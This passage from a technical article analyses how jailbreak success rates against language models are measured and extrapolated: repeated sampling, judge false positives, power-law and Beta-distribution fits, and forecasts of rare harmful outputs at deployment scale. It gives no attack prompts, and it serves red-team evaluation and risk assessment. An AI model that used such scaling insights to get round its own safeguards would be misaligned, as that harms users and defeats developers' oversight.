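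In the paper's example, seven of ten answers are clearly harmful and three are borderline, with a 50% chance of a "harmful" verdict each time they are judged. Judging each answer once gives an average success rate of 85%. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts out of ten lowers the rate to 70%, because a borderline answer gets ten such verdicts only 0.1% of the time.

Requiring unanimous verdicts removes random false positives but also rejects real hits. If a judge flags a harmful answer 80% of the time, it does so ten times in a row only 10.7% of the time. A majority of nine verdicts would flag the same answer 98% of the time. Neither rule helps when a judge makes the same mistake every time, as a judge at temperature 0 may do.

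The size of the fall is also uncertain. The main text describes a set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points, while the appendix gives 1,000 prompts. Ten prompts with five random seeds each would make 50 runs, which would fit the reported 96% and 80% (48 and 40 runs). The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. Its introduction claims that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates single-verdict success by up to 54 points, but its results describe a fall, from 86% to 32% for one method at k = 10.

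A separate procedure submits each attack prompt to the model k times during the attack search and keeps the prompt only if the judge flags every response. Prompts selected with k = 10 scored 12 to 30 points higher on the ten-verdict test than those selected with k = 1. As described, this procedure does draw k responses, so it corresponds to the all-k rate p^k.

### Does one hit count?

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that single-attempt success rates are too high, and Feng and colleagues argue that they underestimate real-world risk. Both can be right about the same prompt, because a single-attempt rate can be far higher than the chance that every attempt succeeds and far lower than the chance that at least one does. If the per-sample rate is 50%, for example, ten attempts all succeed 0.1% of the time, and at least one of the ten succeeds 99.9% of the time.

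One argument against counting a single hit is that models and judges are random. A prompt that succeeds once in ten attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time, so a high at-least-once rate may be due more to the number of attempts than to the quality of the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with one. Any request with a per-sample rate of 1% would succeed within 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that the first attack is better. They suggest giving the second attack 392 attempts as well.

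This argument is sound for ranking attacks, and it supports reporting k with every success rate. But it doesn't show that rare hits are harmless, and requiring all k attempts to succeed would badly understate some risks. For example, a prompt that yields dangerous instructions nine times out of ten would usually fail a test that requires ten successes in ten attempts.

Feng and colleagues argue that the at-least-once rate for a large k measures operational risk more faithfully than the rate for one attempt, because attackers need only one success and can automate thousands of attempts. Jones and colleagues add that for high-stakes risks, even a single failure can be catastrophic.

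These premises are plausible for a determined attacker, but the conclusion also requires that the outputs counted as successes are actually harmful. Feng and colleagues treat the attacker, the model and the judge as one random process, so a false positive counts as a successful attack. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate of the Augmentation method against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was 97.6% under one of their judges and 88.0% under the other. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of either figure comes from harmful outputs. The audit by Schwinn and colleagues gives reason to expect a substantial share of false positives in attacks with many attempts. It covered the same Llama model and tested one of those two judges, the HarmBench classifier, although a different judge had flagged the outputs it examined.

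Much of the dispute disappears once each side states the question it is trying to answer. One confirmed hit is enough to show that a model has ever produced a behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of comparisons. Predicting whether anyone will get a harmful answer requires the at-least-once rate. To show that a prompt will work whenever someone uses it, an evaluator needs the all-k rate or simply a high per-prompt rate.

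Jones and colleagues define measures for two of these questions in the same paper. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one hit when the model answers each of many prompts once. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose per-prompt rate exceeds a threshold, so a prompt counts only if it produces the behavior routinely. If 10,000 prompts each have a rate of 0.1%, the behavior frequency at a threshold of 50% is zero, but the aggregate risk is 99.995%.

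One of the two remaining disagreements is over a factual question, whether extra hits from repeated sampling come from harmful knowledge that the model usually withholds or from incoherent text that the judge wrongly counts as a hit. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves this open but takes its 42% and 50% figures as a hint that withheld knowledge plays a part. Careful human review of hits from current models could settle much of this question.

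The other disagreement is about what the attacker can do with one success among many failures. Someone who wants a harassing message can recognise it immediately, and someone who wants working code can run each answer. If 999 answers are refusals and one contains correct instructions for something dangerous, the useful one is obvious. But if the other 999 are plausible and wrong, and testing them is slow or risky, the attacker may have to pick one without testing it. The chance of success is then close to the per-sample rate of 0.1%.

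## How the at-least-once rate grows with repeated attempts

If a prompt has a per-sample rate of 1%, each extra sample multiplies the chance of no hit by 0.99. About 69 more samples halve that chance, no matter how many the tester has already drawn. This exponential decay holds for any single prompt with independent samples, because the chance of no hit in k samples is (1−p)^k, where p is the per-sample rate.

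Averages over whole benchmarks fall much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that the average pass@k approached 100% along a power law. A 2024 study of repeated attacks reported the same pattern for the average attack success rate. Both studies fitted this form, where ln is the natural logarithm:

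−ln(average at-least-once rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When the at-least-once rate is close to 100%, the left side almost equals the no-hit share, which is the chance of no hit in k samples, averaged over prompts. Under this law, each halving of the no-hit share takes more samples than the last. With b = 0.4, each halving multiplies the total number of samples needed by 5.7, so a tester who has drawn 100 samples per prompt needs a total of about 570 per prompt to halve the share once and 3,200 to halve it twice.

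Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted this form to data from both studies. For seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, b rose from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. For text attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, b was between 0.26 and 0.49.

Some of these fits cover only the early part of the curve. For the smallest Pythia model, the fitted pass rate rises from 0.03% with one attempt to 26% with 10,000. At 26%, the left side of the formula is 1.34 while the no-hit share is 0.74, so the formula does not yet describe the approach to 100%. For the largest Pythia model, the pass rate rises from 1.6% to 87%, which is much closer to 100%.

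### Why the average falls more slowly than any one prompt

After k samples, almost every prompt with a rate well above 1/k has had a hit. At a rate of 5/k, for example, the chance of no hit is under 1%. The prompts still without a hit are therefore mostly those with rates around 1/k or lower, and their rates get smaller as k grows. Schaeffer and colleagues show that although each prompt's chance of no hit falls exponentially with k, the share of prompts without a hit follows a power law if the prompt set contains the right proportion of very small rates.

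Their first theorem gives the proportion. Let f(p) be the density of per-prompt rates, so that the area under f between two rates is the share of prompts between them. If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) for small p, with C and b both positive, then for large k:

−ln(average at-least-once rate) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which is just a number once b is fixed. Γ(1) is 1 and Γ(0.4) is about 2.2.

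The proof starts from the no-hit share, which is the integral of (1−p)^k × f(p) over all rates. For small p, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp turns the integral into k^(−b) times C times the integral of u^(b−1) × e^(−u), which is Γ(b). Taking the logarithm at the end doesn't change the result, because −ln(1−x) is close to x when x is small.

The second theorem is the converse. If −ln of the average rate behaves like A × k^(−b) for large k, then the density near zero behaves like (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1). The theorem assumes that no group of prompts has a rate of exactly zero and that the density doesn't oscillate wildly near zero.

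The exponent b describes how prompts are distributed across small rates. When b is 1, the density is flat near zero, so among prompts with rates below 0.1%, one in ten has a rate below 0.01%. When b is 0.4, about four in ten do. Every exponent Schaeffer and colleagues fitted is below 0.5, so if the power law holds, these benchmarks contain many prompts with rates too low to measure directly.

### The evidence from 128 problems and 159 prompts

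Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on 128 MATH benchmark problems, using Brown and colleagues' Pythia data, and on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using data from the 2024 attack study. The curve for each individual problem or request fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

The paper computes each curve with the subset estimator, which uses only the number of hits c and the number of samples n. When k is much smaller than n, this estimator gives a nearly exponential curve regardless of the order of the hits, so the plots can't show whether the attempts were independent.

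The distribution of rates across prompts is better evidence, since it could have had any shape. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a flexible distribution with a power-law density near zero fitted the data well. They had to fit the distribution's upper limit too, because for most models even the easiest prompt had a rate far below 100%, such as 1% or 10%.

Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was an exception because its average attack success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the limit of 10,000 attempts, so no group of requests had extremely low success rates that would slow the average down. The curve for each request was still exponential.

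The attackers sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, which leads to overestimates of small rates, as in the example of the tester who stops at the first head. The mathematics data don't have this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the correction as minor, but they suspect the stopping rule explains why their two ways of estimating b agreed less closely on the attack data.

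Schaeffer and colleagues also conjecture that benchmarks show this distribution because designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to publish striking patterns such as power laws. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the model. Feng and colleagues similarly describe their own fitted values as properties of one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge.

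### A worked example: rates that follow Beta(1,99)

A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α+β). With α = 1 and β = 99, the mean is 1% and the density is 99 × (1−p)^98, which is nearly flat near zero. Half the prompts have rates below 0.7%, and 9.4% have rates below 0.1%.

The average no-hit share is the integral of (1−p)^k × 99 × (1−p)^98, which has an exact answer:

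no-hit share = 99/(99+k)

Feng and colleagues prove the general formula for any α and β, and it reduces to this one.

At k = 100, the share of prompts with no hits is 99/199, so the at-least-once rate is about 50%. It would be 63% if every prompt had a per-sample rate of 1%. At k = 1,000, the at-least-once rate is 91%, compared with nearly 100% for equal per-sample rates. Reaching 99% takes 9,801 samples per prompt, compared with 459 for equal rates.

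The prompts that remain after many misses have much lower rates than the original set. After k misses, the chance that the next sample from such a prompt is a hit is 1/(100+k), which falls from 1% at the start to 0.5% after 100 misses and 0.09% after 1,000. It falls because prompts with higher rates have dropped out of the group, not because the model has changed. Half of the original prompts have rates above 0.7%, but after 1,000 samples they make up only about one in 2,200 of the prompts without a hit.

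The density is flat near zero, so the first theorem gives b = 1 and a no-hit share of about 99/k. This approximation is 9.9% at k = 1,000, where the exact value is 9.0%, but at k = 100 it is 99%, about twice the exact value of 49.7%.

Even when a distribution leads to a true power law, the curve doesn't follow it at small k. The local exponent at a given k is the value of b that a power law would need to fall as steeply as the curve does there. In this example it is k/(99+k), which is 0.09 at k = 10, 0.50 at k = 100, 0.91 at k = 1,000 and 0.99 at k = 10,000.

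### Other ways for the curve to end

The power law holds only if the prompts include rates arbitrarily close to zero but none at exactly zero. A real prompt set may not meet these conditions. The table shows the no-hit share for five sets of prompts, all with a mean per-sample rate of 1%.

| Per-prompt rates | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
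| Beta(1,99) | 90.8% | 49.7% | 9.0% | 0.98% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 2% | 90.6% | 43.1% | 5.0% | 0.50% |
| Evenly spread from 0.1% to 1.9% | 90.6% | 41.8% | 2.0% | 0.00003% |
| One prompt in ten 0, the rest 1.11% | 90.5% | 39.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

**A group with rate zero.** As before, prompts that never show the behavior limit how high the at-least-once rate can go, so the no-hit share in the last row never falls below 10%. At k = 1,000 that is hard to distinguish from the 9.0% for Beta(1,99), but by k = 10,000 the share for Beta(1,99) has fallen below 1%, while the share in the last row is still about 10%.

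The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the rates start at zero or at 0.1%. At k = 100, their no-hit shares differ by little more than a percentage point. By k = 10,000, the share in the third row has fallen to 0.5%, following a power law, while the share in the fourth is almost zero. Schaeffer and colleagues derive both results. Rates spread evenly from zero give a power law with b = 1, while rates spread evenly from any point above zero eventually give exponential decay.

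Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, put the power law and the exponential into one formula. Let p_min be the lowest rate in the population of prompts, and let the exponent ν describe how thinly prompts are spread just above it, with c a constant. For large k:

no-hit share ≈ c × Γ(ν+1) × (1−p_min)^k × k^(−ν)

If p_min is zero, the exponential factor is always 1 and only the power law remains, with ν in the role of b. If p_min is above zero, the exponential factor dominates once k is well above 1/p_min. With p_min = 0.1%, this factor is 0.90 at k = 100, 0.37 at k = 1,000, and 0.00005 at k = 10,000. If both p_min and ν are zero, the result is a constant, which corresponds to a group with rate zero.

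Halder and colleagues report that, without an attack, the no-hit share for models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell roughly as a power law with repeated attempts. Under a strong attack, it fell exponentially. For a smaller Llama model, the rates for most requests were close to zero without an attack, but under attack even the safest requests had a rate of about 10%. At that rate, the chance of no hit in 50 attempts is only 0.5%. An OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law even under attack.

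They interpret the change as a real effect of attack strength on the model, and build a theoretical model from the physics of disordered magnets that shows the same two regimes. The far ends of their measured curves are less certain because their code couldn't resolve no-hit shares below about 0.1%, so some curves end in a meaningless straight line.

Any benchmark has a finite number of prompts, J, so its average no-hit share is the average of J exponentials. If no prompt's rate is exactly zero, the prompt with the lowest rate, p_min, eventually dominates, and the share becomes (1−p_min)^k / J. The no-hit share of every such benchmark therefore eventually decays exponentially, even if its prompts came from a population with a perfect power law.

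In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli argues that this explains the reported crossover. The paper tested open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, each using a new random variation of the input. The average curve followed a smooth law until the request with the lowest rate dominated the average, and then became exponential.

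Biroli then repeated the calculation on 300 random subsets of the requests at each of several sizes. Larger subsets departed from the smooth law at larger k. If the model had a minimum rate on all requests, the departure point would stop moving once a subset was large enough to include requests near that minimum. It kept moving up to 400 requests, which supports the finite-set explanation for these models. This result doesn't rule out a real minimum under the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues used, which Biroli's model doesn't cover.

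The Llama 3 8B result fits any of these explanations. If the rates of 159 prompts were drawn from Beta(1,99), every prompt would produce at least one hit within 10,000 attempts 21% of the time, so complete success doesn't prove that the population has no prompts with tiny rates. The speed at which the curve rose is stronger evidence.

### A power law or a drifting exponent

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In the paper's model, rates across prompts are log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so very low rates become scarce faster than under any power law. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the fitted median rate is 1.2%. On the log scale, one standard deviation below the median is 0.21%, and two standard deviations below is 0.036%.

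A log-normal distribution therefore gives a local exponent that keeps changing as the number of attempts grows. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli concludes that there is no fixed exponent.

A rising local exponent isn't enough to distinguish Biroli's formula from a Beta distribution, because the exponent also rises at first under a Beta distribution. With the fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's formula gives local exponents of about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 at k = 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Beta(1,99) gives 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99, so the two curves are almost equally steep up to 1,000 attempts and differ clearly only at 10,000. Biroli does have measurements at 10,000 attempts, and also compares how well the two laws predict that range from the first 100 attempts. The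 next section covers the errors in those predictions.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The useful evidence is at large k, where few prompts still have no hit. A tester would need the number of hits for every prompt, including those with none, from runs that continue after the first success. Several hundred prompts with 10,000 samples each would let the tester compare the Beta and log-normal curves. Adding more prompts would then show whether the point where exponential decay begins keeps moving.

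A prompt with rate zero is harder to identify. After 10,000 samples without a hit, the rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, by the rule of three. Under the stricter of Biroli's labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a hit. Taking ten times as many samples of these requests would help show whether their rates are zero. If they all are, all 43 will still have no hit. If the requests come from the tail of a power law with b = 0.4, about 17 will still have no hit, and with a local exponent of 1.5, only one or two will.

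False positives from the judge can make the observed curve approach 1 exponentially at large k. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers on every prompt, no prompt has an observed rate below about 0.1%, and the curve turns exponential after a few thousand samples whatever the model does. Measuring the curve at k = 10,000 therefore requires a false-positive rate well below 0.01%, or a person who checks the hits.

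Biroli's results suggest that the choice of judge matters in practice. Granite Guardian, a judge model, flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A blind human audit confirmed only 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of the classifier's. Under Granite's labels, the curve for the smaller Qwen model turned exponential at around 100 attempts. Under the classifier's labels, it had not turned exponential by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law put the change at about 20,000.

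A stricter judge finds lower rates, so the finite-set argument also predicts that the change comes after more attempts. But most of Granite's flags were wrong, so the change at 100 attempts probably reflects Granite's errors more than the model's behavior. Halder and colleagues used a single small judge model, Mistral-7B, for their growth curves, and false positives may account for part of their exponential decay too.

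### Repeating one input or varying it

Brown and colleagues sampled many answers to the same problem, so all the randomness came from the model's choice of tokens. In the attack studies, each attempt usually used a new variation of the request, which added randomness in the input because some variations are more likely to work than others.

Biroli's model separates the two. Suppose a tester draws N random variations of one prompt and M answers to each, and let p_v be the rate for variation v. Then:

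chance of no hit = [average over variations of (1−p_v)^M]^N

With one answer per variation (M = 1), the chance of no hit is (1 − mean rate)^N, as with fresh random prompts, so it falls exponentially with N. With a single variation (N = 1), it is the average of (1 − p_v)^M over variations, the same kind of average that produces a slow curve over many prompts.

Suppose the per-sample rates of a behavior across variations of one prompt follow a Beta(1,99) distribution. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once in 1,000 answers is then 91% if all the answers are to one random variation, 99.9% if 100 answers are to each of ten random variations, and 99.996% if each answer is to a different random variation.

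In Biroli's model, the density of p_v near zero is a power law, so Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem also applies within a single prompt. If one randomly chosen variation is repeated, the no-hit share falls as a power law in M. At a temperature of 1, the median exponent is 0.12 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.41 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 2.5 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. With an exponent of 0.12, drawing ten times as many answers to the same variation reduces the no-hit share by only about a quarter.

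Adding answers per variation has nearly the same effect as adding variations when M is small. If M × p_v is well below 1 even for the variation with the highest rate, (1−p_v)^M is close to 1 − M × p_v, and the average again depends only on the mean rate. Biroli checked that the mean is stable by measuring it twice for each request, once with 100 variations and 300 answers to each, and once with 10,000 variations and one answer to each. On a logarithmic scale, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.96 for the larger Qwen model and 0.85 for the smaller one.

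A per-prompt rate can be the rate for one exact wording or the mean over many variations of it, and the two can differ widely. If a developer samples 1,000 answers to one wording of a request and finds no hits, the rate for that wording is probably below 0.3%. The mean rate over other wordings could still be 1% or more, in which case someone who tries a new wording each time would have at least a 63% chance of a hit within 100 attempts.

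## Predicting rates at more attempts or more queries than were tested

A tester who draws 100 samples per prompt may want the at-least-once rate for 1,000 attempts, and a developer who tests 1,000 queries may want to predict what will happen over 100,000. Both forecasts need an assumption about rates that the test was too small to measure, since no formula gives an unbiased estimate for more attempts than the tester drew. To forecast more attempts, researchers usually assume a shape for the whole distribution of per-prompt rates. To forecast more queries, they can assume a shape for only the upper end, which contains the most dangerous queries.

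### Fitting a Beta distribution to hit counts

The beta-binomial model assumes that per-prompt rates follow a Beta distribution and that samples from each prompt are independent. Averaging the binomial formula over the Beta distribution gives the chance that a random prompt produces c hits in n samples:

P(c hits in n samples) = C(n,c) × B(c+α, n−c+β) / B(α,β)

Here B(a,b) is the beta function, Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a+b). The tester calculates this probability for each prompt's hit count and multiplies the results. A computer then searches for the α and β that make the product largest, a method called maximum likelihood.

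The fit works because variation in the rate between prompts changes the distribution of hit counts. The table shows the share of prompts with each number of hits in ten samples, for two populations that both have a mean rate of 10%.

| Hits in 10 samples | Rates follow Beta(1,9) | Every prompt 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 5.7% |
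| 4 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 or more | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Counts from 100 prompts in roughly the proportions of the middle column would be more than 10,000 times as probable under Beta(1,9) as under equal rates. The tester needs at least two samples per prompt to estimate both α and β, because with only one sample every count is 0 or 1, which is enough to estimate the mean rate but not how much rates vary across prompts.

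Once the tester has α and β, the at-least-once rate at any k is one minus the no-hit share:

no-hit share = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

For Beta(1,9) this simplifies to 9/(9+k), so the at-least-once rate at k = 100 is 91.7%. Applying the one-prompt formula to the mean rate of 10% would give almost 100%. Averaging the plug-in estimates across prompts would give 52.6%, because the plug-in estimate assigns a rate of zero to the 47.4% of prompts with no hits. Under the fitted model, a prompt with no hits in ten samples has an expected rate of 5%.

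### The anchored formula

Feng and colleagues use the fitted α but replace β with a measurement. For large k, the no-hit share under a Beta distribution is close to a constant times k^(−α). Dividing its value at N attempts by its value at n attempts cancels the constant, which leaves:

at-least-once rate at N = 1 − (1 − at-least-once rate at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 40% of prompts within 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.4. The share of prompts with no success is then 60%. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, which gives 23.9%, so the predicted at-least-once rate is 76%.

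That prediction assumes that the power law already holds at 100 attempts. A Beta distribution with α = 0.4 gives 40% at 100 attempts only if β is about 39, and the exact curve then reaches 73% at 1,000. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing n and N in the formula with n + β + (α−1)/2 and N + β + (α−1)/2. The correction makes little difference when β is small, as it was in most of their fits.

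The error can be much larger if the other 60% of prompts can never produce a hit, because the at-least-once rate then stays at 40% however many attempts the attacker makes. The hit counts can help detect this. Under the fitted Beta distribution, about 17% of prompts would have exactly one hit in 100 samples and another 9% would have exactly two. If the curve had levelled off because the susceptible prompts all had rates of 10% or more, almost no prompts would have one or two hits. Feng and colleagues also describe a version of the model with a share of unbreakable prompts, but their main predictions don't use it.

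### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested their method in 12 settings, combining three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. In each setting they made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests. They drew 100 of those attempts per request at random, predicted the at-least-once rate at 1,000 attempts, and compared the prediction with the rate calculated from all 10,000. They repeated the draw five times.

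The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 individual errors. The table shows four of the settings.

| Setting | Measured at 1,000 | Plug-in prediction | Anchored prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
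| Augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, model judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B, model judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

The average error of 1.66 points includes five settings where the measured rate was above 98%, which leaves little room for error. In the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points for the anchored formula and 17.2 for the plug-in estimate, so the anchored formula was still more accurate. But its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 settings and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but haven't explained it.

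The fitted exponents also explain why Augmentation overtook ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini. Under the HarmBench classifier, α was 0.37 for Augmentation and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so the no-hit share fell much faster for Augmentation.

To check the Beta assumption, Feng and colleagues compared the observed counts with those the fitted model would produce. Nine settings passed at the 5% level, one was marginal and two failed. A pass means only that 159 requests were too few to rule out a Beta distribution. The two that failed had more requests with rates near 0% or 100% than a Beta distribution allows. The average prediction error was 2.9 points in the three settings that didn't pass and 1.2 points in the nine that did, so the check is a useful warning of larger errors.

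Feng and colleagues also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three settings, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and one target was almost within the range they had sampled. Longer extrapolations are far more sensitive to α. In the example with 40% at 100 attempts, reaching 95% would take about 50,000 attempts if α = 0.4, 14,400 if α = 0.5, and about 400,000 if α = 0.3.

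Tironi and colleagues tested a similar method on tasks instead of attacks, using released results for 104 model-benchmark pairs with 80 attempts at every task. They fitted mixtures of up to four Beta distributions to a few attempts per task, and chose the number of distributions using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. In 95% of fits this gave a single Beta distribution, which is the plain beta-binomial model.

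With five attempts per task, the fitted model predicted performance at k = 60 with 2 to 10 times less error than the plug-in estimate. That range comes from averaging the all-k rate and the mean of the at-least-once rates from k = 1 to k = 60. Results for the at-least-once rate itself are similar. The table gives the average error in percentage points at k = 60.

| Task collection | Tasks per benchmark | Plug-in, 5 attempts | Beta fit, 5 attempts | Beta fit, 60 attempts | Subset estimator, 60 attempts |
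|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, older contests | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics, mostly newer contests | 30–53 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The science benchmark has about a hundred times as many tasks, which probably explains much of its smaller error, since every task adds information about the same two parameters. With 60 attempts per task, the subset estimator is more accurate than the Beta fit in all three collections. The comparison favors it somewhat, because Tironi and colleagues took the subset estimate from all 80 attempts as the truth, and those 80 included the 60. But even with all 80 attempts, the Beta fit was off by 1.4 points on the first collection because it assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution. They recommend the subset estimator whenever every task has at least k attempts, and the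 fitted model for larger k.

Their method also gives confidence intervals. For 20 models on a 30-task mathematics contest, with five attempts per task, all the 95% intervals for pass@60 contained the figure from 80 attempts. The intervals were 25 points wide on average. This was an easy test to pass, because the intervals allow for variation between different sets of 30 tasks, whereas the 80-attempt figure came from the same 30 tasks.

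### Straight lines and sampling budgets

Earlier forecasts fitted a straight line to the at-least-once curve on logarithmic axes and extended it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give several reasons this works badly. The points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k beyond the tester's budget.

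As an example of the last problem, suppose the share of prompts with no hit after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The curve falls quickly at small k, where the first term dominates, and slowly at large k, where the second does. On log-log axes, a straight line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that about 1.3% of prompts will still have no hit after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 4.0%.

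Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed fitting a distribution instead of a line. Their method sorts prompts into bins by observed share of hits and fits a Beta distribution with an adjustable upper limit to the number of prompts in each bin. In simulations, its error in the exponent was about a tenth of the line's error. Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers, and in the later one they report that the binned method put too many prompts at low rates when they simulated rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. They instead fit the beta-binomial model directly to the counts. They also found that the adjustable upper limit did not improve predictions, although it had been necessary for a good fit in the earlier paper.

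Kazdan and colleagues compared the three methods against a reference of 10,000 samples per problem. They gave each method an average of between one and 100 samples per problem and predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000. The beta-binomial predictions were at least as good as the others for every model, budget and k tested. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical model to coding tasks and uses it to judge whether further sampling is likely to help.

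A tester with a fixed budget has to decide which prompts to sample most. Kazdan and colleagues give the next sample to the prompt that looks hardest so far, favoring prompts with few attempts, because the smallest rates determine the curve at large k. They justify this with a calculation for the plug-in estimate. If the tester knew every rate, the estimate at k attempts would be most precise when the number of samples for a prompt with rate p was proportional to the square root of p × (1−p)^(2k−1).

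For k = 100, that rule gives a prompt with a rate of 1% about 4,000 times as many samples as a prompt with a rate of 10%, because the 10% prompt is almost certain to produce a hit within 100 attempts. Prompts with a rate of 1/(2k), or 0.5% here, get the most samples. Prompts with lower rates get fewer, because a prompt with a far lower rate will almost certainly have no hit at k = 100. In simulations, the method did much better than equal sampling when a few prompts were very hard and the rest easy. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate its benefit from that of the better model.

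The beta-binomial fit can handle unequal numbers of samples per prompt because each prompt contributes the probability of its own count. It can also handle stopping at the first hit, which biases a simple share of hits, because a run of 99 misses followed by a hit has the same probability under the model whether the tester stopped because of the hit or had planned 100 samples.

Adding prompts often helps more than adding samples per prompt. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 samples in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 1,000 prompts and ten samples each. With their real attack data and about 800 samples in total, the average error was 3.0 points for 80 requests with ten attempts each. It was about 3.4 points for 40 requests with 20 attempts each and for 159 requests with five attempts each.

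### A forecast for a current model

Tironi and colleagues' data include a 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but only on mathematics and science questions. Feng and colleagues left out expensive models such as GPT-5.2. Published safety tests of current models often include just enough data to try the method, but not enough to check its predictions.

In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success in 200 attempts. A Beta distribution that matches both figures has α of about 0.21 and β of about 38. It predicts that about 57% of scenarios, or 23 of 40, would have at least one success within 2,000 attempts. If the other 27 scenarios were immune, the figure would stay at 13. The two published figures determine the two parameters exactly, so checking the distribution's shape would require more data, such as the number of successes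 in each scenario. The attacker also adapted, which the Beta distribution doesn't account for.

### From a small set of queries to a large one

In deployment, the number of different queries also grows, and many receive only one answer. The chance of at least one hit then depends only on the mean per-prompt rate, as with fresh random prompts. This mean is hard to estimate because a few rare queries can account for most of it.

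Suppose one query in 10,000 has a 50% chance of producing the behavior and the rest never produce it. A test of 1,000 queries contains no such query 90% of the time, in which case the tester measures a rate of zero. A deployment with 100,000 queries would have about ten of them, and a 99.3% chance of producing the behavior at least once.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast the rare queries from the worst ones in the test. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the behavior, including queries that would usually produce a harmless answer, and extrapolate the highest rates. The procedure has six steps:

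1. Draw m evaluation queries from the same source as the deployment queries.
2. Estimate the per-prompt rate p of each one.
3. Convert each rate into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Keep the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of evaluation queries that score at least as high. The highest has a share of 1/m and the tenth highest 10/m.
5. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
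6. To forecast n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a rate with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

For example, suppose that among 1,000 evaluation queries the highest rate is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%, and that the line runs through both points. The corresponding values of −ln p are 4.61 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by a third. It falls to 3.07 at 10,000 queries and 2.05 at 100,000, which gives forecasts of 4.6% and 12.9% for the highest rate. Taking the logarithm twice keeps the forecast between 0 and 1, whereas extrapolating tenfold growth in the rate itself would give 100% at 100,000 queries and 1,000% at a million.

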